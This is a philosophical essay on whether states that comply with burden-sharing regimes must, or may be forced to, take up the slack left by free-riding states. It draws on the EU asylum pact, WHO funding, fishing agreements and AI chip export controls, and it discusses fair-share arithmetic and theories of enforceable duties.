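# Whether Compliant States Can Be Made to Carry the Burdens That Free-Riding States Leave

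## The question and the distinctions it needs

States often share burdens, for example by splitting the cost of a health agency or dividing asylum seekers among themselves. Some states never sign up, and others sign up but do little, so part of the work stays undone. Philosophers who write about "taking up the slack" ask whether the states that did their part owe anything more, and whether anyone may make them supply it. The debate developed around cases of drowning children, world poverty and refugees, and most of its examples are still of these kinds.

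The European Union's 2024 regulation on asylum and migration requires member states to help the countries under the heaviest migratory pressure. Each state owes a "mandatory fair share", based equally on population and total GDP, and may contribute by taking people in, sending money, or lending staff and equipment. The regulation does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out. Hungary and Slovakia have no opt-out, but they were the only two countries that pledged nothing to the first pool, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda 30.000 reubicaciones de migrantes y 600 millones en ayudas* (2026). Euronews' *How EU countries watered down plans to relocate asylum seekers* (2026) put relocations for 2026 at fewer than 9,000, against an annual minimum of 30,000. Two refusals cannot explain a gap that size, since any state may lawfully pay instead of relocating anyone.

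The states that did contribute may then have to do more. Under Article 63 of the regulation, when relocation pledges fall too low, contributing states must take over asylum cases that would otherwise belong to the countries under pressure. That looks likely to happen in 2027. The Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026) records that home affairs ministers settled the pool for that year on 3 December, and Infostart's *Migrációs paktum* (2026) puts their relocation pledges at 10,732. A total below 60 per cent of the reference number, which is 30,000, is enough to trigger the duty. No state has to take over cases beyond its fair share, though Article 63 does not specify how money a state has already paid counts toward that cap. EU law therefore requires nothing more of a state that has done its whole share, but philosophers disagree about whether morality does.

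### Duty, justice and force

A state's *fair share* is the part of a common burden it would bear if everyone who owed a part did it. *Slack* is the part left undone because some do less than their fair share, and *slack-taking* means doing more than one's fair share to make up for it. A *compliant state* has done at least its fair share. Under *partial compliance*, some of those who owe a duty perform it and others do not. *Taking up the slack?* (2013), by the political philosopher David Miller, describes the general case, in which many agents could together avert some harm, the work divides fairly among them, and some who could have done their part choose not to.

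That last condition matters because a state that the rules excuse has not shirked, so the gap it leaves is not slack. Infostart values the pledges for 2027 at about €371 million in total, or 62 per cent of the €600 million target. But Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain are due to receive help and need not give any, and The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* lists six more states with full or partial deductions. Those ten have roughly two-fifths of the Union's people and a third of its output, so their excused shares may account for nearly all of the shortfall.

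Peter Singer's pond example simplifies the problem further. In the version Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss in *Partial Compliance Theory*, ten children are drowning and ten adults stand on the shore, any one of whom could save all the children. Each adult ought to save one child, but nine adults walk away. Ought the adult who stays to save the other nine children as well? Does she owe it to them, so that she would treat them unjustly by going home after a single rescue? May a policeman, or one of the nine who left, force her back into the water? Most people are confident that she ought to save the other children, but much less confident about the answers to the other two questions.

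A *duty of justice* is a duty to give others their due, such as the duty to repay a loan. Kugelberg and Stemplowska contrast what people are due with what it would merely be nice or good for them to have. A *duty of beneficence*, which writers on refugees often call a humanitarian duty, is a duty to help others from one's own resources. Paying off a stranger's loan would be an example, if anyone ever has a duty to do it.

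The label matters because many writers hold that others may enforce duties of justice, and many of them deny this of duties of beneficence. Miller, for instance, holds that a compliant state has a humanitarian obligation to do more, but that nobody may enforce it. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, argues that the duty to take up slack is always enforceable, though she defends that duty only for people in dire need. Her ground is the need itself, which is also the usual ground for beneficence. So it would be rash to infer enforceability from the label without further argument.

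A *claim-right* is a right that someone else act in a certain way, and its holder may demand the act. A lender, for example, has a claim-right to repayment from the borrower. It is harder to say who holds the claim-right when a state has a duty to take up slack. It might be the refugee still waiting for protection, or a state that has already taken in more than its share, but the state that shirked seems the least plausible holder.

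A duty is *enforceable* if others may rightly use force or penalties to get its bearer to perform it. Enforcement comes in degrees, and Hungary's dispute with the EU over asylum shows the milder ones. According to stol.it's *EU-Asylpakt*, the European Commission has withheld €31 million in migration funding on the ground that Hungary's breaches of asylum law mean it hasn't met the funding conditions. This is conditional pressure, because the Commission withholds the money until the state acts. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice went further and imposed a penalty of €200 million plus €1 million a day. Hungary did not pay, so the EU now deducts the penalty from Hungary's EU funds. Physical force would be a stronger form of enforcement, but no one has proposed it for asylum quotas.

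Stemplowska counts both sheer force and threatened penalties as coercion. It is less clear whether conditional pressure, such as withholding a benefit, also counts. That seems to depend on whether the state had a right to the benefit, since withholding a gift differs from withholding a debt. The purpose of the pressure also matters. The court penalised Hungary for its own breaches. Fining a state that had done its whole share because it declined to do Hungary's as well would need a different justification.

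Who enforces a duty can matter as much as how forcefully they do it. *Standing* is the moral position that entitles a particular agent to demand or enforce a duty. A state that has shirked may lack standing, even against a state that does owe the duty.

### Outsiders, defaulters and targets

An *outsider* is a state that never joined the regime, so it breaches no treaty by ignoring it. Denmark is an outsider to the asylum pool. A *defaulter* is a state that accepted the regime's duties but fails to perform them, as Hungary and Slovakia did in the first round. States move between these positions. Hungary has since changed its government, and Infostart reports that for 2027 it has offered help in kind worth €9.96 million and Slovakia has offered €5.9 million in kind. Ireland was outside the regulation when the EU adopted it but has now pledged €13.48 million.

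The United States' exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) is harder to classify. When it joined in 1948, the United States reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it met its financial obligations for that fiscal year. It gave notice in January 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) reports that about $260 million of its dues for 2024 and 2025 were still unpaid when the notice period ended. WHO's members then agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. That suspension makes sense only if the United States is still a member. The United States is perhaps best described as a defaulter on the old dues and, at least in its own eyes, an outsider for any later ones.

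Some regimes also have a *target*, the state whose conduct or capabilities the members want to restrain. An arms embargo has one, but the asylum pool does not. *Free-riding* is taking the benefit of a common effort without bearing a fair share of its burdens. Outsiders and defaulters can free-ride, but a target cannot, because the members aim the effort at it and it has no share to bear. An embargoed government that buys rifles elsewhere may be doing wrong, but it is not free-riding. Some outsiders are not free-riding either, because they gain nothing from the regime or are too poor to owe a share.

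International law limits what a treaty's members may demand of an outsider. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. For obligations, Article 35 requires the state to accept expressly in writing (United Nations, 1980). *Article 34*, a commentary chapter on the rule, traces it to the sovereignty and independence of states but adds that it is not absolute. Under Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, for example, a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders through international custom. Members cannot get around the rule by forcing an outsider to consent, because Article 52, reproduced by AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization), makes a treaty void if it was procured by the unlawful threat or use of force.

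A state may still have a moral duty, because Article 34 concerns only what treaties create. Suppose nine of the adults at the pond agree on who will save which child, and the tenth refuses to take part. The agreement does not bind her, but she ought to pull a child out anyway, because that duty never came from the agreement. Miller similarly observes that states' legal obligations to people fleeing other states are narrow and mostly negative, and then asks what states owe them morally. A treaty still matters morally, because it can settle who does what when fairness alone leaves several answers open.

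The same reasoning applies to the compliant state. It consented to its own share, so unless the treaty provides for more, a duty to do extra has to rest on something other than its signature.

### What outsiders leave behind

Another of Miller's examples is an agreement on ocean fishing, in which each country gets a quota and the quotas together keep stocks from running down. Suppose one coastal state stays out and its boats fish freely. The members could do more of the same work, cutting their own catch further so that the stock still holds. They could also take on the cost of policing the outsider by sending patrol boats and tracing the fish that reach their markets. Even if they do neither, their fleets may be undercut and lose customers to an outsider with more fish to sell at a lower price.

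Philosophers have mostly written about one kind of burden, which is doing more of the same work. WHO is a recent instance. The American withdrawal opened a funding gap of roughly $600 million through the end of 2025, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. China voluntarily promised an extra $500 million over 2025 to 2030, and Switzerland $80 million over 2025 to 2028. The WHO secretariat had told members that it would budget for less rather than redistribute the American dues among them, and the agency cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Dues for the remaining members still rose by 20 per cent, as The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports. It is arguable how much of that rise counts as covering for the United States, since WHO also wants higher dues to depend less on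 voluntary gifts. The people the regime was meant to serve bear whatever nobody covers, and Swissinfo mentions disruption to tuberculosis treatment and maternal care.

Policing a gap protects the value of work the members have already done, but it doesn't directly relieve anyone's need. The case for it therefore depends on how much value there is to protect. Being undercut is different again, because a state suffers that loss without doing anything, and the question is whether it must stay in the regime as the loss grows. An argument that a state must shelter another thousand refugees would not show, without further steps, that it must also pay for patrol boats or let one of its industries shrink.

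Extra effort must also be able to achieve something. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside a version of the pond in which saving a single child takes all ten adults, because the one who stays behind can't save anyone alone. Regimes that work by withholding goods or gathering information can come close to that version, and two such regimes concern artificial intelligence (AI).

Chip export controls restrict sales of the specialised chips used to train the most capable AI systems, and of the machines that make those chips. Only a few countries produce either. The United States and some of its allies withhold them from certain buyers, mainly in China, the target of the controls. The controls work only to the extent that buyers cannot get equivalent goods elsewhere. If a producing country does not join, its firms can supply what firms in the participating countries have stopped selling, a practice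 known as *backfilling*. A participating country that responds by tightening its own controls may lose more sales without restraining any buyer.

Compute reporting laws require a developer to notify a public authority when it trains a model above a *compute threshold*, an amount of calculation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The amount of calculation is a rough guide to how capable a model may be. If a country has no such law, other countries cannot easily make up for it, because their authorities generally have no power over a company that trains and sells models only in that country. A developer that would rather not report can move there, and the country may still benefit from any warnings the reporting states pass on.

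## Fair shares and the size of the gap

### The arithmetic of a share

Let *B* stand for the whole burden, and give each state that owes a part of it a weight *w*, a number for how much it ought to carry relative to the others. If *W* is the sum of all the weights, a state's fair share is

*B* × *w* / *W*

Suppose some states do nothing and the rest hold a fraction *p* of the total weight *W*. To finish the job, the performing states have to divide *B* over weights that add up to only *pW*. Each one's recalculated share is then *B* × *w* / (*pW*), which is its old share divided by *p*. At *p* = 0.8 each does 25 per cent more, and at *p* = 0.5 each does twice as much. At Singer's pond one adult in ten stays, so *p* is 0.1 and she has ten children to save instead of one.

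The extra load grows faster than the loss of weight. When the first tenth of the weight drops out, the remaining states do 11 per cent more. When *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, their load rises from 2 to 2.5 times the fair share. Any cap on what a state must add therefore limits how much lost weight the others can cover. If no state has to do more than double its fair share, for example, the performing states cannot close the gap once the others hold more than half the weight.

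Most shirkers do part of their share. If that part is a fraction *q*, the multiplier for the performing states falls from 1/*p* to (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))/*p*. For example, if the performing states hold two-fifths of the weight and the others do two-thirds of what they owe, the performing states must do 1.5 times their fair share rather than 2.5 times.

The size of *B* depends partly on the choice of climate target. The chapter *Mitigation Duties* reports a 2022 estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that the world could emit at most another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of holding warming to 1.5 °C, or 1,150 billion for a 67 per cent chance of holding it to 2 °C. A state that cuts enough to meet its share of the 2 °C target might still fall short of its share of the 1.5 °C target.

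The weights are more contentious. Suppose three states must pay $120 million a year between them to police a fishing agreement. One is rich and has few boats, one has a middling income and did most of the past overfishing, and one is poor and lives off the catch. With some invented but not outlandish weights, their shares in millions of dollars might look like this:

| Basis for the weights | Rich state | Middling state | Poor state |
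|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (national income) | 72 | 36 | 12 |
| Benefit (expected future catch) | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Causal contribution (past overfishing) | 12 | 84 | 24 |

If the middling state pays $36 million, it has paid its full share by capacity or by benefit, but less than half its share by causal contribution. The choice of weights also changes how much a departure adds to the burden on the remaining states. If the rich state leaves, the other two must pay 2.5 times their shares by capacity, 1.25 times by benefit, and about 1.11 times by causal contribution.

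The right weights seem to depend on why states owe the burden. Capacity is the natural measure for rescue. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, imagines three drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom could save two children as easily as the other could save one, and concludes that the stronger swimmer ought to save two. Causal contribution suits the repair of damage, but it suits refugee protection badly, because the collapsed state that drove people out cannot shelter them. Benefit suits ventures that states undertake for mutual gain. It makes little sense for asylum, where the main beneficiaries are the refugees themselves and nobody proposes charging them. The EU's asylum formula, which weights population and GDP equally, is essentially a measure of capacity.

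### Whom to count

*W* is the sum of the weights of everyone who owes a part, whether or not they do it. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, states the principle behind this, that fairness spreads a common burden over all those who should contribute, not only those who do. A defaulter therefore counts towards *W*. Whether an outsider counts is harder to settle, and the answer changes how much the members owe. Suppose an outsider would hold a fifth of the total weight if counted, and the members carry the whole burden either way. If the outsider owes a part, the members' fair shares cover only 80 per cent of the burden, so they do 25 per cent more than they owe. If it owes nothing, their fair shares add up to the whole burden, so they do exactly what they owe.

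The best-known argument that an outsider may owe something for a benefit it never asked for is the *principle of fair play*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put forward in 1955. Hart held that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. The easy cases involve benefits that people choose to take. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko 2020) gives the example of Alice, who goes to a potluck supper without bringing a dish and eats what her neighbours have cooked. Almost everyone agrees that she has done something wrong. The outsider to a fishing agreement looks a lot like Alice, since it sends boats to catch fish that other fleets have spared.

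When other countries contain an epidemic, an outsider's population is safer, and its government cannot decline the benefit. Robert Nozick thought that benefits people receive without a choice create no obligation. In his example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, some of your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people a day to play records, read the news and tell stories over it. Your turn comes after 138 days. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but Nozick denied that you must give up a day, because a group cannot oblige people to contribute by thrusting benefits on them. John Rawls, who had taken up Hart's idea in the 1960s, later restricted it in a similar way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the principle binds only those who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just arrangement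 or taken advantage of its opportunities.

Klosko replies that Nozick chose a trivial benefit. On his account, people can owe a contribution for goods they cannot refuse if three conditions hold: the goods are worth the effort of providing them, nobody could have a satisfactory life without them, and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. A neighbourhood radio show fails the second condition, but national defence meets it, and Klosko lists public health among goods of the same kind. He thinks it hardly matters that nobody asked for such goods, since anyone would want them and would accept heavy burdens if that were the only way to get them.

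Several critics accept that people ought to contribute in these cases but think Klosko gives the wrong reason. Leslie Green argues that if everyone desperately needs something that takes cooperation to provide, it is wrong not to help provide it, whatever one has received. That is a *natural duty of justice*, a duty people have as moral agents, without having promised or accepted anything. In Rawls's version, people must support just institutions that apply to them, and they must help to set up just arrangements where none exist, at least when this is only a small burden.

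Klosko tests the two explanations by comparing two cases. Anne is protected by a community's defences but pays nothing towards them. Ben lives outside the protected area and also pays nothing. If the duty were simply to help supply an essential good, the community could complain equally about both, but its complaint against Anne seems much stronger. The comparison seems to show that receiving a benefit matters, but it doesn't show that Ben owes nothing. If he were rich and the community poor, many people would say that he ought to help.

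Natural duties have other weaknesses. Klosko points out that most people think the duty to rescue lapses when it is very burdensome, whereas defending a country can be very burdensome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes *particularity* as the main objection to natural duty theories. A general duty to support just institutions does not explain why someone owes support to one particular set of them. This objection may be weaker for states than for citizens, at least where only one global regime addresses the problem.

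Klosko wrote about citizens, so applying his account to states takes a further step. That step looks sound for a rich outsider that other countries shield from epidemics, but doubtful for a poor one, because rich members may have written the rules, in which case the condition of fair distribution fails. Fair play is a poor basis for duties concerning asylum, since asylum mainly benefits refugees, and the natural duty of justice is a better one. Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, notes that he, Miller and their fellow theorist Matthias Hoesch disagree about slack but all accept that every state has a natural duty of justice to support building a fair refugee regime. If they are right, Denmark's opt-out from the asylum pool settles its legal position but does not remove it from *W*.

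### Murphy's view

Performing states would have to take on the recalculated share to meet the whole burden, but the philosopher Liam Murphy denies that they have a duty to do so. A review of his *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) summarises his *compliance condition* as the view that morality should not demand more of a person who complies than it would if everyone complied. Under this condition, a performing state's share stays at *B* × *w* / *W* however far *p* falls.

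Murphy's reason is his view of beneficence. Each person has an individual duty not to harm others. But the duty to help, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain his view, falls on the whole group of people in a position to help, and each person owes a fair part of it. If some members fail to do their parts, the others' parts don't change.

Murphy thinks a larger demand would not be unfair in the standard sense, because a principle that requires everyone to make up for shirkers makes the same demand of everyone. Horton answers with the case of a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to a month of extra work for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden demands a second month before he will hand over the rations, and adds that he treats all the prisoners this way. Jake can still complain of unfairness because the warden has broken their agreement, even though he does the same to everyone. Horton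 argues that a demand to do more than one's fair share is likewise unfair, even if it applies to everyone.

If the objection is about fairness, though, it probably cannot be absolute, since unfairness comes in degrees and other considerations sometimes outweigh it. In Horton's example, Jane and John come across two drowning children, and either adult could save both with little sacrifice. John refuses to help. On Horton's reading, Murphy has to say that Jane need not save the second child, which very few people will accept. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy as allowing an exception in special emergencies, though not in repeated ones. Horton avoids the problem by holding that the unfairness to Jane is slight and a life easily outweighs it, but that the objection gains force as the extra burden grows and may prevail when the burden is large enough. On this view, a state's objection would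 be weak if it were asked for an extra 25 per cent and strong if it were asked for ten times its share.

Finley instead attributes the unfairness to John, rather than to the principle that requires Jane to go back into the water. John has wronged the child he should have saved, and he has also wronged Jane by leaving her to do his share. Finley holds that this gives Jane a claim against John, perhaps for compensation, but is inclined to think that it does not reduce what she owes the child. That seems right when the extra burden is modest. But the claim is of little use to Jane if John will never honor it, and then it is hard to see why she should have no objection at all to a very heavy burden.

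Kugelberg and Stemplowska press two other objections to Murphy, both of which depend on his shares being fixed. Fixing them requires choosing a moment to count the helpers and the people in need. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, with more on the way, any moment for the count looks arbitrary. It would be more natural to redo the division whenever someone leaves, so that when five of the ten adults go, each of the remaining five owes two rescues, but Murphy cannot accept that without giving up his view.

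Their other objection comes from Victor Tadros. Ten adults stand by the pond, and one of them quickly saves all ten children without noticeable sacrifice. If what each person owes does not depend on what others do, the other nine still have a duty to save one child each, though no children are left in the water. Murphy might answer that their duties lapse because nobody can now perform them. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that he would then be admitting that a person's duty depends partly on what remains to be done after others have acted.

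Tadros's case refutes the idea of a share that can never change. It is less damaging to the compliance condition as the review words it, because that condition only sets a ceiling. Duties can shrink when others do more but can't grow when others do less. One reason for this asymmetry is that nobody can complain that having less to do is unfair.

The ceiling still needs a starting moment. Many regimes between states, unlike ponds, set shares afresh every year, but this can pass the free riders' unmet share back to the compliant states. Suppose 100 people a year need shelter, and states with a fifth of the weight never take anyone. In the first year the compliant states shelter 80 people and leave 20. If those 20 are still waiting when the next year's shares are set, the burden is 120 and the compliant states' part of it is 96. Their yearly intake climbs towards 100, which is what they would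 have sheltered by taking up the slack from the start, but about 25 people are always left waiting.

Murphy could refuse to count refugees left unhelped the year before. But two refugees with the same need would then have different claims to help, depending on whether some state had already failed one of them. That is hard to defend, especially since many refugees are fleeing somebody's wrongdoing. Kugelberg and Stemplowska observe that people do not generally think a wrongdoer's responsibility for a harm excuses everyone else from helping the victim.

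Naima Chahboun, a political theorist at Stockholm University, partly defends Murphy's view in *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), arguing that three common objections to fair shares fail to rebut it. On Chahboun's reading, fair shares can support duties to third parties at least as extensive as the duty to take up slack. This is possible because defenders of slack-taking usually excuse a state once the burden becomes unreasonable, and a full fair share of a very large problem might exceed that limit. Chahboun also points out that Murphy's critics tend not to explain where the duties of those who comply end. Dividing shares by *p* cannot set that limit, because the result grows indefinitely as *p* approaches zero.

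### Five states and thirty refugees

Owen gives an example that shows how recalculation affects the states that do their share. Five states have identical capacities, and a sixth has collapsed. State A, the collapsed state's only neighbour, shelters 12 units of refugees. State E shelters 6, and the other three shelter 4 each. The total is 30, so a fair share is 6. The three states refuse to take any more, and nobody can make them. Owen thinks that E should take 3 units from A, as a matter of justice. The formula gives the same result. A and E hold two-fifths of the weight and the others do two-thirds of their shares, so the multiplier is 1.5 and A and E should each carry 9.

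Hoesch objects that the transfer only moves the inequality around. It narrows the gap between A and E but widens the gap between E and the three shirkers, and measured from the ideal of 6 units each, neither distribution is better. On one measure he is right:

| | A | E | Other three | Total deviation from 6 | Total squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 12 | 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 48 |
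| After the transfer | 9 | 9 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 30 |

Before the transfer, A is 6 units over its fair share and the three shirkers are each 2 under, so the deviations add up to 12. Afterwards, A and E are each 3 over and the shirkers are still 2 under, so the total is still 12. Squaring the deviations before adding them gives one excess of 6 more weight than two of 3, and on that measure the transfer is a clear improvement.

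The squared measure is better if each additional refugee is harder to accommodate than the last, which Owen thinks is typical. A health service that copes comfortably with 6 units may be stretched by 9, and each unit beyond that needs extra resources to make up for the strain. Suppose that sheltering *n* units costs *n*². A's last three units then cost 19, 21 and 23, or 63 in all. Sheltering the same people would cost E 13, 15 and 17, or 45 in all. The transfer therefore saves 18, which equals the drop from 48 to 30.

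If costs were constant, the saving would disappear, and if one large reception system were cheaper per person than two smaller ones, moving people to E would waste money. Even then, Hoesch's charge would not quite hold, because the sum of the gaps between every pair of states falls from 36 to 30. The gaps between E and the three shirkers widen by exactly as much as the gaps between A and the shirkers narrow, but the gap of 6 between A and E disappears.

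The transfer does not shelter anyone new, because A had already taken up all the slack. The two willing states only had to decide how to divide it. If Murphy's ceiling applied to states, neither A nor E would owe more than 6 units, and the duty to take the other 6 would stay with the three states that refuse to act.

### When more effort can close a gap

Owen's example works because a place in E is as good as a place in A. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) showed that many shared goods do not work this way. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer described two alternatives. Under a *weakest-link* rule, the amount available to everyone equals the smallest contribution, and under a *best-shot* rule, it equals the largest.

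Refugee places and WHO dues are both counted as a sum of contributions. If one contributor gives 10 less, another can make up the difference by giving 10 more, so the share formula applies without adjustment.

Even then there may be a physical limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes goods that people produce by giving up resources from goods they produce by restraining themselves, and nobody can restrain an activity further than stopping it. Suppose five states each catch 100,000 tonnes of fish a year from a stock that can bear a total of 300,000. Each must cut its catch by 40,000 tonnes. If one stays out and fishes as before, the other four must cut 50,000 each. If three stay out, the remaining two must stop fishing, and if a fourth leaves, the last state cannot save the stock even by stopping. In practice the limit would come sooner, because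 the outsiders would probably catch more as the members caught less.

The usual example of a weakest-link good is a low island where each resident builds the dike along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a resident whose dike is already higher than that achieves nothing by raising it further. Port inspections under a fishing agreement may work in the same way, since illegal catches tend to go to the port that checks least. In such cases a willing state can help only by strengthening the weakest point, for example by paying for inspectors in another country's port. That needs the other country's consent, which a country outside the agreement may well refuse. If it does, a duty to take up slack would require little of compliant states, however rich and willing they were.

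With a best-shot good, such as the discovery of a vaccine, one success is enough for everyone. If the best-placed country does not try, another capable country can supply the whole good. Extra effort by the others adds little, so it makes little sense to divide the work by weights. The other countries can instead share the cost by each paying part of the successful country's bill.

These differences also affect how many states shirk. Hirshleifer argued that weakest-link goods suffer less from undersupply than ordinary public goods and best-shot goods suffer more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, in which people's behaviour strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. The goods differ because shirking is least tempting where nobody else can make up for it and most tempting where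 one willing party can do everything. The islander who neglects the dike floods along with everyone else, while a country that leaves vaccine research to others still gets the vaccine.

A recognised duty to take up slack may add to that temptation. Chahboun's *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory* compares the situation to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. If every state knows that the willing will cover for the unwilling, each has a reason to commit itself irrevocably to doing nothing before the others do the same. For example, a government might close its reception centres and leave its neighbours to cope. If too many states try this, *p* falls so low that the remaining states cannot fill the gap, and more people go without help than if nobody had expected a rescue. Finley's partial answer is that a shirker still owes its original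 share even when it can predict that others will step in. This settles who is to blame but, as Finley concedes, does nothing to reduce the temptation.

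## What makes a moral duty enforceable

A state that counted on others to cover for it still owes its own share, but it doesn't follow that anyone may force it to contribute. People have many duties that nobody may force them to perform. Someone who never thanks the friend who nursed her through an illness has behaved badly, but it would be worse for a neighbour to threaten her until she wrote a thank-you letter. Most people do think, however, that someone may be forced to pay an overdue tax bill. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference for more than two centuries and still disagree.

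### Kant and Mill on compulsion

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for tying rights to force. In *The Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), he holds that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. A wrong is therefore an act that hinders such freedom. Force also hinders freedom, but force that merely stops a wrong removes a hindrance, so Kant concludes that it is consistent with everyone's freedom. In his example, a creditor's right to repayment includes the authority to make the debtor pay, not just to remind him of what reason requires. Kant treats the right and the authority as the same thing.

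Kant excludes beneficence from the enforceable duties for two reasons. First, questions of right concern how one person's free action affects another's freedom of action, not what the other person wishes for. Second, duties of virtue are duties to have certain ends, such as the happiness of others, and no outside authority can make anyone adopt an end. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Kant allows that laws may command actions that tend towards such an end. A ruler could therefore force a rich man to feed the hungry, even without being able to make him care about them. The exclusion must then rest on the first reason, which seems to imply that an adult who walks away from a drowning child hinders nobody's freedom, and hence that nobody may force her to go back and help.

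In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought this principle often allows society to force people to help, because a person can harm others by inaction as well as by action. In his view, society may compel a person to give evidence in court, to bear "his fair share in the common defence", and to save a life where that is obviously his duty.

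Mill extends the example of defence to any joint work necessary to the interest of the society whose protection a person enjoys. That wording gives no ground for compelling somebody who lives outside the society and gets nothing from it. Mill also mentions a fair share here, which he does not do in the example of saving a life. Later in the book he adds that "some equitable principle" should fix each person's share, but he does not say what that principle is.

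Mill also wanted society to be cautious about compulsion. It should normally make people answer for harm they do, but only in exceptional cases for harm they fail to prevent. Even in a clear case, society may have reason to hold back, because a person may act better when left to his own discretion or because trying to control him may cause worse evils than it prevents. His conscience should then judge him all the more strictly, since nobody else will. For Mill, then, a duty that nobody ought to enforce may be as serious as any other, because the only objection may be to the use of force.

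### Gilabert's definition of a duty of justice

Pablo Gilabert's *Justice and Beneficence* (2016) keeps Kant's connection between rights and force but leaves room for Mill's reasons against enforcement. It defines duties of justice as duties to preserve or promote people's access to important goods or conditions to which they are entitled. Such duties are *prima facie* enforceable, meaning there is a reason to enforce them, though other reasons may outweigh it. Enforcement is justifiable on balance if it is necessary for securing people's access or contributes strongly to it, and if it is feasible without unreasonable burdens.

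Even debts are subject to the limit on how burdensome a duty can be. Gilabert imagines Federico, who must make a payment tomorrow and could raise the money only by selling his home and everything else he owns and gambling the proceeds at a casino tonight. Repaying a loan is clearly a duty of justice, but it would be unreasonable to demand this of him, because the claims of debtors matter to justice as well as those of creditors. So the fact that a duty lapses once it becomes too burdensome does not show that it was only humanitarian.

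Gilabert denies that a duty is one of justice just because enforcing it is justified. A state may rightly make people contribute to things that nobody has a right to, and he suggests public funding for opera houses as an example. That example is weak because many people think it wrong to tax anyone for opera. His better example is people who, through their own fault, repeatedly squander the resources they receive. They may have used up whatever they were entitled to, but it could still be right to tax others to help them again.

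Gilabert also denies that a duty of justice must be one that should be enforced on balance. People may have a duty of justice not to speak to others in racist ways, even if it would be a bad idea for the state to police conversation. This is consistent with his definition, which requires only that the duty be prima facie enforceable. He is even willing to treat prima facie enforceability as a typical feature of duties of justice rather than an essential one.

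On Gilabert's account, the importance of the right, together with feasibility and the burdens involved, explains why others may enforce the duty, but enforceability does not make it a duty of justice. Miller uses enforceability to distinguish duties of justice from other duties, a use that the political philosopher Laura Valentini has criticised. If Gilabert is right, enforceability is at best a sign that a duty is one of justice.

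A duty that leaves its bearer a choice may still be enforceable. If Gillian must help some destitute people but may choose which ones, an enforcer seems to have no particular act to compel. Gilabert proposes requiring her to show at set times that she has helped somebody, or else pay a penalty. The state could instead tax her and let officials decide whom to help, though this only transfers the discretion to them. The EU's asylum pool resembles the first solution, since each state must contribute but may choose how.

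Gilabert thinks the reason behind the duty remains even when force is not feasible or would be too burdensome. Agents may have to honour it in some other way, or work to change the circumstances that stand in the way.

### Enforcing contributions to a shared good

Allen Buchanan argued in "Justice and Charity" (1987) that it can be right to force people to contribute to some collective goods even if nobody has a right to those goods. Gilabert reports that Buchanan's examples were clean air, energy conservation and national defence, and doubts them because people may have rights to all three. That objection seems to weaken the examples more than the thesis. If people have a right to clean air, Buchanan has given a second reason for making polluters pay.

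In *Universal Health Care and Enforced Beneficence*, Christoph Hanisch reconstructs the argument Buchanan made in a 1984 article on health care. It starts from the duty to help people in dire need, which even most libertarians accept. Buchanan adds that some kinds of help work best through one large scheme. Suppose that a network of clinics costs $10 million and will open only if 100,000 people give $100 each. A willing donor reasons that her $100 will be surplus if enough others give and lost if too few do. The chance that her gift will decide the outcome is minute. She can do more good by giving the money to a small local project, and if everybody reasons as she does, the clinics never open, even though nobody is being selfish.

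Buchanan calls this a problem of coordination, and adds a second, *assurance*. The donor may suspect that other people will hold back out of self-interest, and she does not want to pay into a scheme that they will leave short of money. A law requiring everyone to contribute would deal with both problems, because it would collect from the unwilling and assure the willing that their own money would do some good. It would also be easier to justify to the willing than most uses of force, since it would secure something they already want.

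*Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, which discusses the philosopher David Schmidtz's work, separates two reasons why someone may not contribute to a public good. She may see that others are giving enough and decide to enjoy the result for free, or she may expect the project to fail for lack of funds. Assuring her that others will contribute helps only with the second reason, so assurance is not the same as preventing free-riding.

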